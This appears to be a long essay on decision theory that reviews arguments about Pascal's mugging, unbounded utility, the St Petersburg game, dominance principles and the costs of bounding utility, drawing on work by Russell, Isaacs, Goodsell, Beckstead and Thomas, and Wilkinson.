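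In Russell's sequel, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang preys on people with unbounded utility functions and will take his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal calls this good news, because each mugging brings him another expected profit. Such an agent isn't quite a money pump, although *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes it as one. In a money pump, an agent likes each trade it makes but ends up with what it had at the start, minus some money. Pascal ends up poor, but with chances of a reward that he values more than the money.

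Threats are different, because a policy of refusing can make the harm less likely. Someone who makes threats only for money has no reason to threaten a person who never pays. Suppose that an agent with a policy of paying has a 10^-12 chance of attracting a threat from someone with real powers, and that 1% of such people carry out the threat even after getting the money. The risk of harm is then 10^-14. If the agent instead has a policy of refusing, suppose the chance of such a threat falls to 10^-15, but the threatener always carries it out. Refusing then has a tenth of the risk of paying, however many lives are at stake, because the number of lives multiplies both risks.

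The result depends on how threateners respond. Some might make threats as an experiment, or out of malice, without caring whether anyone pays. If such people make the chance of a genuine threat to a refuser 10^-13, refusing is ten times as risky as paying, and the agent should pay when the stakes are high enough. The agent also has to commit to refusing beforehand, or choose by policy as Mowshowitz recommends, because refusing can't prevent a genuine threat that someone has already made.

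Under favourable assumptions, then, a policy of refusing can make an agent immune to offers that are threats. It can't make the agent immune to gambles or shifts, because the agent's reputation doesn't affect a lottery with known odds. Mowshowitz suggests in the comments that the policy could have vast effects even when the mugger makes a promise rather than a threat, since similar agents in other worlds would be making the same choice. But the agent would need a reason to think those effects favour refusing. He also says that, before meeting any mugger, he thinks genuine ones are too unlikely to be a large source of gains, which is another appeal to low credence.

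### Planning for mistakes

Russell considers whether Pascal could protect himself by making a plan the night before. If Pascal expects to update his credences correctly, planning makes no difference, because the best plan is to accept every offer that will have positive expected utility when he hears it. But he might expect to misjudge the odds. Suppose his estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. They will then be too high on average. If the correct probability is 10^-15, for example, the average of 10^-14, 10^-15 and 10^-16 is about 3.7 times that. Long shots will therefore tend to look better to him than they are.

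In Russell's main example, the true chance that a mugger is honest is centred on 10^-16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The error in Pascal's estimate has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If Pascal estimates a mugger's honesty at 10^-12, Russell calculates that he should divide that estimate by 225. He would therefore refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times the wallet's value, but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times.

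That discount appears to be a miscalculation. Expected utility depends on the average of all the values the true probability might have, and a few unusually high values dominate that average. Under the model as Russell states it, the estimate of 10^-12 should rise by a factor of about 2.6, so Pascal should accept both offers. An estimate of 10^-10 should fall, but only by a factor of about nine. On either calculation, the mugger can overcome the correction by promising more, so planning for mistakes doesn't provide even immunity to offers.

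Arnauld thinks the exercise is more useful for donors. He imagines people in the twenty-first century choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project that might help far more people. They may overestimate the project's tiny chance of success, but nobody is raising the stakes each time they lower their estimate, so even a modest correction could make the nets the better choice.

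## Do the axioms of expected utility allow unbounded utility?

An agent that refuses the mugger because its money has better uses, or because it follows a policy of refusing, can keep its unbounded utility function. But the axioms of expected utility theory may not permit such a function, in which case an agent that has one is irrational whatever the mugger offers. Whether the axioms permit it depends on whether they have to cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

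For gambles with finitely many outcomes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms permit any utility function, including an unbounded one. The expected utility of such a gamble is always finite, so the agent can rank any two gambles, and the ranking is transitive. Mixing both with the same third gamble shrinks the gap between their expected utilities but can't reverse it, so independence holds. Continuity also holds. For example, if three gambles have expected utilities of 0, 3 and 1,000,000, the agent is indifferent between the middle one and a gamble that gives the best with a probability of 3 in a million and the worst otherwise. Each offer in Bostrom's dialogue is a finite gamble, so Pascal violates none of the four axioms by handing over his wallet.

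### The St Petersburg game

The St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, has infinitely many possible prizes, all of them finite. A dealer flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The player wins 2 if that happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past every finite number.

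In the original game the prizes were money, and Bernoulli replied that an extra coin matters less to someone who is already rich. This reply works for those prizes. If the game pays in happy days instead of coins, its expected utility for the logarithmic agent from the devil's deals is about 0.72, roughly the same as getting four or five days for certain. But as Beckstead and Thomas note, economists have known at least since Karl Menger's work in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, some version of the game has infinite expected utility. For the logarithmic agent, the dealer can offer 99 days, then 9,999, then 99,999,999, doubling the number of nines each time. These prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the expected utility is infinite. For the agent whose utility always stays below 1, the expected utility is finite whatever the prizes are.

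Suppose from now on that the prizes are in Utils, and imagine a shortened version of the game that pays nothing if the first k flips are all heads. It has k possible prizes, each of which adds 1 to the expected utility, so it is worth k Utils. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so an agent should value it at more than k Utils, whatever k is. The agent should therefore prefer the game to a guaranteed 1,000 Utils, although the chance of winning at least that much is 1 in 512. It should also prefer the game to a guaranteed million Utils, for which the chance is 1 in 524,288.

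This breaks the continuity axiom. The agent prefers the game to 4 Utils, and 4 Utils to nothing, so continuity requires a probability p at which it is indifferent between 4 Utils for certain and a chance p of playing the game. But a chance p of playing the shortened game is worth p × k Utils, which is more than 4 once k is greater than 4/p. So any chance of playing the full game, however small, is better than 4 Utils or any other finite amount. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965. An agent with unbounded utility therefore can't satisfy all the axioms if they cover the St Petersburg game.

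### Better than every prize

One could give up continuity, which already rules out infinitely good outcomes and has fewer defenders than the other axioms. But the game also conflicts with dominance principles that are harder to reject.

One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one bet pays 3 on heads and 1 on tails, and a second pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Both are certain to pay at least 1 and have an even chance of paying at least 2, but only the first can pay 3. The first therefore dominates the second, even though it pays less on tails. The principle of stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer the dominating prospect.

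Beckstead and Thomas use two related principles. Under outcome-outcome dominance, a prospect is at least as good as another if it would turn out at least as well no matter what happens. Under prospect-outcome dominance, a prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The St Petersburg game is better than each of its own prizes, so by prospect-outcome dominance it would have to be better than itself.

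They show that every reckless ranking has this problem, whether or not it comes from averaging utilities. Because the ranking is reckless, for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than getting x₀ for certain. There is also a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than getting x₁ for certain, a payoff x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than getting x₂ for certain, and so on. The proof then combines these payoffs into a single gamble that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

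Outcome-outcome dominance implies that this gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ and otherwise nothing, which is better than x₁ for certain. It is also at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃, which is better than x₂ for certain. By transitivity, the gamble is then better than each of its own outcomes. A reckless agent must therefore give up transitivity or one of the two dominance principles. The usual choice is to give up prospect-outcome dominance and keep outcome-outcome dominance, since it is very hard to see how an option that never turns out worse could be worse.

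### Savage's bound

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences among acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and his framework allows any such assignment, including the St Petersburg game. Six of his axioms establish expected utility for acts with finitely many outcomes, and he added a seventh, P7, to cover the rest. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) describes P7 as requiring a prospect's value to lie between the values of its possible outcomes. Roughly, if an agent prefers one act to every possible outcome of another, it must rank the first act at least as high as the second.

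Two St Petersburg games with separate coins show why this limits utility. Game B pays the usual prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, while game A pays one Util more each time, giving 3, 5, 9 and so on. Game A is better because its prizes are larger at the same odds. But the agent prefers B to every prize that A could pay, because each is a finite number of Utils. P7 then requires the agent to rank B at least as high as A, which contradicts A being better. Savage recognised this and accepted that utility has a limit.

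His result gives people a reason to accept a limit on utility only if they accept P7. A defender of unbounded utility will point out that P7 looks very much like the principle in dispute.

### The sure thing, extended

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, offer a better argument. They start from the sure-thing principle, one of the most widely accepted ideas in decision theory. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

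Russell and Isaacs extend the principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle applies to any finite or infinite list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true and each has a positive probability. Under this principle, if option B is at least as good as option A given each possibility on the list, then B is at least as good overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one of them, it is strictly better overall.

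Their main character, Lin, values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in dollars. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 plus a ticket to another such game, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. The ride there and back costs $50. The tickets offer the same prizes at the same odds, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for the stranger's game has already landed and that his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

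She would have gone home after any other result too, because every result is a finite sum. So her strategy of going and then keeping the ticket was certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home.

Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which Lin loses money because she foresees her own change of mind. The stranger is coming to tell her what her ticket has paid and to offer his own ticket, whose coin nobody has flipped yet, for hers plus $100. Lin knows that she will accept, because whatever payout he reports will be finite. But before she hears it, she would rather keep her ticket and lose $50 than end up with his ticket and $100 less, so she will pay $50 to avoid the meeting if she can. She is then paying to avoid information, even though she could meet him, refuse the trade and keep her money.

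Defenders of expected utility usually fault agents who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle because these agents choose strategies that are certain to do worse than others, sometimes pay to stay ignorant, and may reject advice from a friend who shares their values and knows more than they do. Russell and Isaacs argue that if these faults are a good reason to accept the principle for finite lists, they are just as good a reason to accept it for infinite ones.

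When the probabilities are given, the extended principle becomes Countable Independence. If each prospect in an infinite list Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, … is at least as good as the corresponding prospect in X₁, X₂, X₃, …, then a gamble over the Ys must be at least as good as a gamble over the Xs with the same probabilities. It must be strictly better if any Y with a positive probability is strictly better than its X. Ordinary independence is equivalent to the same condition for finite lists.

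This excludes the St Petersburg game, which is a gamble over its prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The game is also a gamble over infinitely many copies of itself with those same probabilities, since the player gets the game whichever copy comes up. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so Countable Independence would make the game better than itself.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, states that, given continuity, Countable Independence is equivalent to having a bounded utility function. Without continuity, it permits some infinite values, but never a series of prizes whose value keeps doubling. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so she compares prospects first by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break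 ties. She satisfies Countable Independence, but she would give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium, so infinite values like hers don't help someone resist the mugger.

### Blue and green coins

A similar trap works on any reckless agent that respects transitivity and stochastic dominance, and it requires only two coins and one exchange. Someone flips a blue coin until it lands tails, then does the same with a green coin. Three tickets award the following numbers of Utils.

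| First tails on flip | Chance | Plain blue ticket | Double blue ticket | Green ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 32 | 64 | 16 |

The prizes keep doubling in the same way. The agent first chooses between the plain blue ticket and the double blue ticket. If it takes the double one, it sees how the blue coin lands and may then swap its ticket for the green ticket, whose coin has not yet been flipped.

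The agent works backwards from the later choice. Suppose it takes the double ticket and the blue coin lands tails on the third flip, so the ticket is worth 32 Utils. The agent prefers the green ticket, a St Petersburg game, to any finite number of Utils, so it will swap. It would swap even if the double ticket were worth a million Utils, so taking the double ticket means ending up with the green one.

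At the start, the agent is in effect choosing between the plain blue ticket and the green ticket. Plain blue offers twice the prizes at the same odds, so it stochastically dominates green, and the agent takes it. If the blue coin lands tails on the third flip, the agent gets 16 Utils. Taking and keeping the double ticket would have given it 32, and twice as much for any other result of the coin flips. For a reckless agent that doesn't average utilities, the payoffs 2, 4, 8 and so on can be replaced with x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with each blue ticket starting further along the list.

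The agent does worse only because it can't trust itself to keep a ticket once it knows what the ticket is worth. It has made no mistake in its reasoning and has no false beliefs. An agent with bounded utility doesn't have this problem. It values the green ticket at a finite amount below its best possible prize, so it would keep a double ticket that turned out to be worth more than that amount.

### Could the axioms cover only finite gambles?

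The simplest reply is that nobody will ever face these gambles. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because no bank could cover all the prizes. Goodsell answers that the player needs only some credence that the dealer would pay each prize, and the expected utility can be infinite even if that credence falls towards zero as the prizes grow. For instance, if the credence that the dealer would pay prize n is 1/n, the expected utility is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. If the credence is 1/n², the total is only about 1.64 Utils.

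How fast the credence must fall depends on the prizes, and the condition turns out to be familiar. Let p(n) again be the agent's credence that the mugger would deliver promise n, and U(n) its utility. Suppose he offers a lottery over his promises, and that the lottery itself doesn't change these credences. Its expected utility is an average of the products p(n) × U(n). If every product is below the price c, the average is too, so an agent that is immune to his offers will also refuse every such lottery. But if the products have no upper limit, he can pick promises whose products are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give them chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. He has then built a St Petersburg game out of promises the agent hardly believes. (De Blanc's theorem about universal priors describes an agent for which every untried action is at least as troublesome as this.)

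Some philosophers would exclude the game by changing the probabilities. Goodsell discusses Martin Smith and Frank Hong, who argue that people know in advance that a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, and that anything an agent knows has a probability of 1. The largest prizes then have a probability of zero. Goodsell objects that people become more certain that the run won't happen when they see the coin land tails on the third flip, so they can't have been completely certain before. This approach also may not exclude a gamble on where a dart lands. Unless the dart is certain to land on one of finitely many points, it has a positive chance of hitting each of infinitely many separate regions of the board. A gamble that pays 1/q Utils for hitting a region of probability q then has an infinite expected utility, because each region adds 1 to the total.

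Another approach is to admit infinite gambles but drop the axioms that then conflict with unbounded utility. Goodsell keeps transitivity, completeness, ordinary independence and stochastic dominance, and uses expected utility to compare gambles with finitely many outcomes. He drops continuity for infinite gambles and rejects the Countable Sure Thing Principle. He proves that the remaining principles are consistent with unbounded utility, so the St Petersburg game doesn't by itself lead to a contradiction.

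The drawback appears in Goodsell's version of an older two-envelope puzzle. Someone tosses a coin repeatedly. One ticket pays the usual St Petersburg prizes counting from the first toss, and another pays them counting from the second. The tickets offer the same prizes at the same odds, so they are equally good. Suppose the agent learns that, after the first toss, it took another n tosses to get tails. The second-toss ticket pays 2^n. The first-toss ticket pays 2 if the first toss was tails and 2^(n+1) if it was heads, for an average of 2^n + 1. So the first-toss ticket is better by exactly one Util whatever n is, yet on Goodsell's view it is no better overall.

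### Accepting dominated choices

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne take the bolder view that rationality does not require an agent to avoid dominated choices in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs find two separate arguments in the 2004 paper.

One concerns cases with infinitely many available strategies, where every strategy may be worse than some other. For example, an agent that must pick a number of Utils could always have picked a larger one, and it seems unfair to call it irrational for that. Lin, however, has only a few strategies, and none of them dominates staying at home.

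The other argument does apply to Lin. Each of her choices was reasonable when she made it, and she lost money only because she couldn't control what she would do later. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne compare such an agent to two players in a game who each act sensibly but do badly together. Russell and Isaacs reply that an agent who loses money in a finite case by violating the ordinary sure-thing principle could use the same excuse. If we accepted it, we would lose one of the best arguments for expected utility.

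Lin could also avoid the loss by planning to go to Long Beach and swap tickets no matter what she learns, and sticking to that plan. In the blue and green case, the agent would take the double ticket and refuse to exchange it. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on decision theory, since the agent would have to ignore its preferences in every decision except the choice of a plan. It is also odd that an agent holding a ticket worth 8 Utils must turn down a gamble it considers better, because of a decision it made before it knew what the ticket was worth.

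Russell and Isaacs's reply is effective against anyone whose reason for accepting ordinary independence is that violating it leads to sure losses. It has less force against someone who finds ordinary independence plausible in itself but finds the infinite version less appealing. Russell and Isaacs are also not certain of their own conclusion. They find nothing wrong with a man who would give up a dollar for any nonzero chance of a longer life, if the extension were long enough. His preferences are enough to generate a St Petersburg game, and Russell and Isaacs say they don't know what to make of this.

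### Infinite payoffs

A reckless agent that accepts the St Petersburg game still has to deal with infinite prizes. Suppose it can choose between a good finite payoff for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily forever. Because it is reckless, it would give up the certain payoff for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some long but finite life. Living forever is better still, so by outcome-outcome dominance and transitivity it would also give up the certain payoff for the same chance of living forever. The same argument works for any finite good and any positive probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this result infinity obsession.

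The finite mugging leads back to Pascal's wager, because an agent that is reckless about finite rewards must also prefer any nonzero chance of an infinite payoff, such as heaven, to any finite payoff. The agent can avoid this only by giving infinite payoffs a credence of exactly zero or by denying that they are better than all finite ones. With a slightly stronger assumption, the agent will also prefer whichever option has an even slightly higher chance of an infinite payoff, and finite goods will matter at most when those chances are equal.

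Beckstead and Thomas raise the possibility that this would change little in practice, because the best way to pursue an infinite payoff may be to help civilisation survive and flourish, which is also the best way to secure a great deal of finite value. But the reasons for acting would change. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be that a longer life gives someone more time to discover a source of infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

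They also imagine a distant future in which people have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. These people can build a finite utopia or spend their resources looking for an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and they will continue even as each failure makes them more certain that it is hopeless.

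### Extending the theory

One can try to say what infinite gambles are worth instead of excluding them. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, does this with two symmetry principles. The ranking of two prospects should stay the same if every utility in both is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it. The ranking should reverse if every utility changes sign. Expected utility theory already implies both principles for prospects that have expected utilities, and Goodsell requires them to hold for prospects that lack them too.

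The effect is surprisingly strong. Consider a game that pays −2 if the first tails comes on flip 1, 4 on flip 2, −8 on flip 3, 16 on flip 4, and so on. The expected utility would be −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 and so on, which never settles. But the game is the same as a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the whole game with every prize multiplied by −2. If its value is v, then

v = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2v) = −1 − v,

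so v must be −½. Goodsell proves this without assuming that the game has a value. If the game were better than −½, the version multiplied by −2 would be worse than 1. The original game would then be worse than an even chance of −2 and 1, which is worth −½, and that is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out its being worse than −½.

With a further assumption about continuity, Goodsell's principles also give a value to the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. The game pays 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, and these payoffs contribute 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on to the expected utility. Reordering these terms can produce any total, but the principles fix the value at the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

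They do not tame the original St Petersburg game. That game is the same as a half chance of 2 and a half chance of the game with its prizes doubled, so its value would have to satisfy

v = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2v = 1 + v,

and no finite number does. On Goodsell's theory the game is still better than every prize it can pay.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, instead gives the St Petersburg game an infinite value. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities as well as the ordinary numbers. An infinite sequence of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on represents an infinite number called ω. Ord adds up the contributions to the game's expected utility from prizes of at most 1, at most 2, at most 3, and so on. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on, which represent the logarithm of ω to base 2,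 rounded down. This is infinite, but much smaller than ω.

With ordinary infinity, the game and a half chance of playing it have the same value, but on Ord's method the half chance is worth exactly half as much. He argues that this weakens a common argument for bounded utility, that infinite expectations make sensible comparison impossible. The method depends on how one adds up the prizes. Adding them flip by flip gives the game a value of ω, so Ord has to specify that the sum goes through the possible levels of utility in order.

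Russell and Isaacs object to any theory of this kind. Suppose there were an outcome whose utility was exactly the infinite number that Ord assigns to the game. That outcome would be better than any prize the game could pay, so dominance favours getting it for certain over playing the game. But the two options would have the same expected utility, so the theory would treat them as equally good. The objection shows that Ord's numbers can't serve as both the expected utilities of gambles and the utilities of outcomes without violating dominance, but they may still be useful for ranking gambles with finite prizes.

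Neither extension makes the agent less reckless, because both agree with ordinary expected utility about gambles with finitely many outcomes. For gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they can make it more reckless. On Ord's method, a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth a trillionth of an infinite number, which is still infinite. An agent that could previously object that the expected utility was undefined now has a definite reason to give up any finite amount of utility for that chance.

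## What does a bound on utility cost?

If the axioms of expected utility have to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they favour a limit on utility. Such a limit can also stop the mugger. Let B be the most that any reward could add to the agent's utility, and let c again be the utility of what the mugger asks for. A promise to which the agent gives credence p is worth less than p × B, so the agent refuses every promise if

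p ≤ c/B.

The agent's credence doesn't have to fall as the promises grow. Bostrom's Pascal could give every promise the same credence, announce it before hearing the offer, and still keep his wallet if the credence was low enough. The agent is also no longer reckless, but it is still not immune to shifts. To resist threats, it needs a lower bound on utility too, and the same calculation applies with the greatest possible loss in place of B.

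The protection a bound gives depends on how high it is. In the table, Pascal's wallet is worth 1 Util and his credence in the mugger's promise is one in 10 quadrillion, as in Bostrom's dialogue.

| Limit B in Utils | Pascal refuses everything at or below a credence of | Most that any promise is worth to him, in Utils |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^-11 |
| 10^10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 |
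| 10^15 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.1 |
| 10^20 | 1 in 10^20 | 10,000 |

With the highest limit, Pascal still hands over his wallet, like the earlier agent that paid without being reckless.

A low limit avoids this but causes problems in choices that involve no mugger. Suppose saving n lives has utility B × n/(n + B), a rescaled version of the levelling function used earlier for happy days. The first life is worth about one unit, and the total never reaches B.

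| Limit B | Saving a million people for certain | An even chance of saving all eight billion | Longest odds at which the agent would give up one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 499,938 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 trillion | 999,999 | about 4 billion | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10^20 | 1 million | 4 billion | about 1 in 10^20 |

With a limit of a million, the agent would rather save a million people for certain than take an even chance of saving everyone alive. A limit of a trillion avoids this preference, but the agent will then let someone die for a slightly better than one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough others. Anyone who wants to treat large disasters roughly in proportion to their size has to accept some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed.

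### What could fix the limit?

An agent that thinks value has no limit can still have bounded utility if it is risk-averse enough. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude pure risk aversion because it concerns the value of outcomes and not only their size.

The agent's reason for refusing the devil's next ticket depends on which kind of limit applies. If value itself is bounded, a life ten times as long is hardly any better. If only utility is bounded, the agent agrees that the longer life would be far better but won't accept a 0.1% cut in its chances to get it. Beckstead and Thomas find the first explanation more natural. They are sceptical of the view that extra years of life have limited value, but cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for its classic statement.

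If the limit comes from an attitude to risk, only the agent's own preferences seem to determine where it lies, since the axioms that require a limit don't specify how high it should be. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, the best-developed rival account of risk aversion, represents an agent's caution by adjusting the probabilities. On that theory, a limit on utility would have to come from something other than caution, most naturally from a limit on value.

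An agent could also choose B so that it refuses the long shots it wants to refuse. But it would then be fitting its values to the conclusion it wants, much as an agent that sets its credence in each promise below c/U(n) fits its beliefs to that conclusion.

### Choices near the limit

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate what happens when an agent gets close to the limit of its utility with a raffle that has a 10% chance of triggering a device that saves 1,000 lives. A new design would save 10,000, but it has a 1% chance of failing when triggered and saving only 999. A further design saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the device saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and nobody if it fails.

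Each change looks like an improvement because the tenfold gain is 99 times as likely as the loss of one life. Together, though, the changes replace a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. A theory on which no number of lives could justify that trade must imply that at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

An agent with a limit of a million lives is less timid about the first 1,000, but it also ends up rejecting a change. It accepts eleven changes, after which the device saves 100 trillion lives if it works and 989 if it fails. It refuses the twelfth, however many more lives the new device could save, to protect one life in a case that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising.

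Distance from the limit also depends on things the agent can't affect. Suppose a galaxy beyond our reach has a one-in-ten chance of containing 10^19 good lives. Prospect A is what happens if the agent does nothing.

| | Chance of 1 in 10 | Chance of 1 in 10 trillion | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 10^19 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Prospect B | 10^19 lives | 10^19 lives | 0 |
| Prospect C | 10^19 + 10^31 lives | 0 | 0 |

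Compared with doing nothing, Prospect B adds a 1 in 10 trillion chance of creating 10^19 lives in our galaxy. Prospect C adds a trillion times that chance of creating a trillion times as many lives. But C succeeds only if the distant galaxy is already full of life, which brings the million-life agent's utility to within a ten-millionth of a unit of its limit. B succeeds when that galaxy is empty, adding almost a million units. The agent therefore prefers B, which has about ten times the expected gain in utility. Similarly, if enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the agent would give only trivial importance to greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty.

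These problems also do not require tiny probabilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a fair coin toss leads to either a very long life or a short period of misery.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter life | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Longer life | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the utility of 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, extending the life to 10^80 years adds less utility than one more second of misery takes away, so the agent chooses the shorter life. Raising the limit only moves the problem to longer lives. With the levelling function and a limit of a million years, the agent makes the same kind of choice once the shorter life reaches about 3 × 10^19 years.

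*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives an example involving the lower limit on utility, which an agent needs to resist threats. The agent chooses between two gambles on a coin flip. In the first, many people live unhappy lives if the coin lands heads, and one person gets a lollipop if it lands tails. In the second, vastly more people live unhappy lives on heads, and two people get a lollipop on tails. If the smaller number of unhappy lives already brings utility close to the lower limit, the agent may choose the second gamble for the extra lollipop. This is even harder to defend than indifference to extra happiness.

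A bound on utility can even make an agent favor long shots. In Beckstead and Thomas's *Lingering Doubt*, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but their historians can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They can choose a policy that would help everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

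Suppose the official history contains the equivalent of 10^13 good lives, the alternative history has no value overall, and the conspiracy theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. The million-life agent would rather give a small benefit to ten people if the conspiracy theory is true than the same benefit to ten billion people if it is false, because it values help 10^14 times as much if the past was bad. This preference is an improbable bet of the kind that some people want a bound on utility to avoid.

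### Should ancient Egypt matter?

The galaxy example resembles an older objection to average utilitarianism, the view that the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On this view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which ethicists have long regarded as absurd. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson raises a similar objection against everyone who rejects recklessness.

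The simplest version of his argument uses Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes their ranking. If we ignore the distant galaxy, Prospect C offers a much higher chance of many more lives than Prospect B, so C is better by stochastic dominance. By Separability, C is still better when we include the galaxy. An agent that judges all such cases this way is never timid, so it is reckless if its ranking is transitive.

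*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that this argument can't be sound, at least if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Suppose W is a St Petersburg game that produces 2, 4, 8, … happy lives, and games X and Y each produce 1, 3, 7, … with the same probabilities. W stochastically dominates both. By Separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

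But Russell uses an extra coin to link the games. If it lands heads, X produces 1 life and Y produces one less than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, X and Y swap payoffs.

| Extra coin | W's prize | X here | Y far away | X and Y together | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

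The two combinations always produce the same number of lives, so neither can be better. Stochastic dominance is very hard to give up, so Separability is the obvious principle to reject. A reckless agent that keeps stochastic dominance therefore has its own strange sensitivity to distant events, because its choice between W and X may depend on whether someone is playing a St Petersburg game in another galaxy. This supports Barrett's claim that some difficulties for moderate views are also difficulties for fanatics.

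An agent with bounded utility can keep Separability if it cares where people live. Russell describes an agent that adds two utilities, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away, each with its own limit. Events here then matter just as much however many lives the distant galaxy contains. But if each limit is a million, two million lives have a utility of 1,000,000 when split evenly between the two places and only about 667,000 when all in one place. Once the utility from the distant galaxy is near its limit, no number of extra lives there can make up for a large loss here.

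### Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson accepts that Separability is false in general, but defends it for background events that are statistically independent of the options. Russell's games are not independent of one another, so the contradiction does not arise for this restricted version. A new Egyptology argument replaces the old one.

Suppose that one option saves a single life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million. The agent is also extremely uncertain about how much value ancient Egypt contained. Each option raises the chance that the total value of the world reaches some given level. Saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by no more than one life. Saving two million makes the difference if the shortfall is anything up to two million lives. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, a shortfall in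 the larger range is almost two million times as likely, so even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the second option is nearly twice as likely as the first to make the difference.

For a suitable spread of uncertainty, the same is true at every level. The risky option then stochastically dominates the safe one, and even an agent with bounded utility must choose it. If independent facts about Egypt are irrelevant, the agent should also choose the risky option without that uncertainty. The argument works for any probability, however small, so the agent must be reckless.

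Wilkinson supports the restricted principle by imagining that the agent learns how much value ancient Egypt contained. Whatever the answer, the agent still faces the same two options, with the same amount added to every outcome. Wilkinson argues that if one option would be better after every possible answer, it must be better now. Learning the result of a St Petersburg game, by contrast, changes the options themselves, so the restricted principle does not lead to the usual contradictions.

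The argument also assumes that adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes the ranking. Most bounded utility functions violate this, because the added amount changes how far the agent is from the bound. Someone who believes that value has an upper limit has little reason to accept the assumption. Even the restricted principle, combined with stochastic dominance, implies nearly all the rankings of expected value theory. An agent therefore could not prefer saving ten people for certain to an even chance of saving 21, though many people would regard that preference as reasonable caution.

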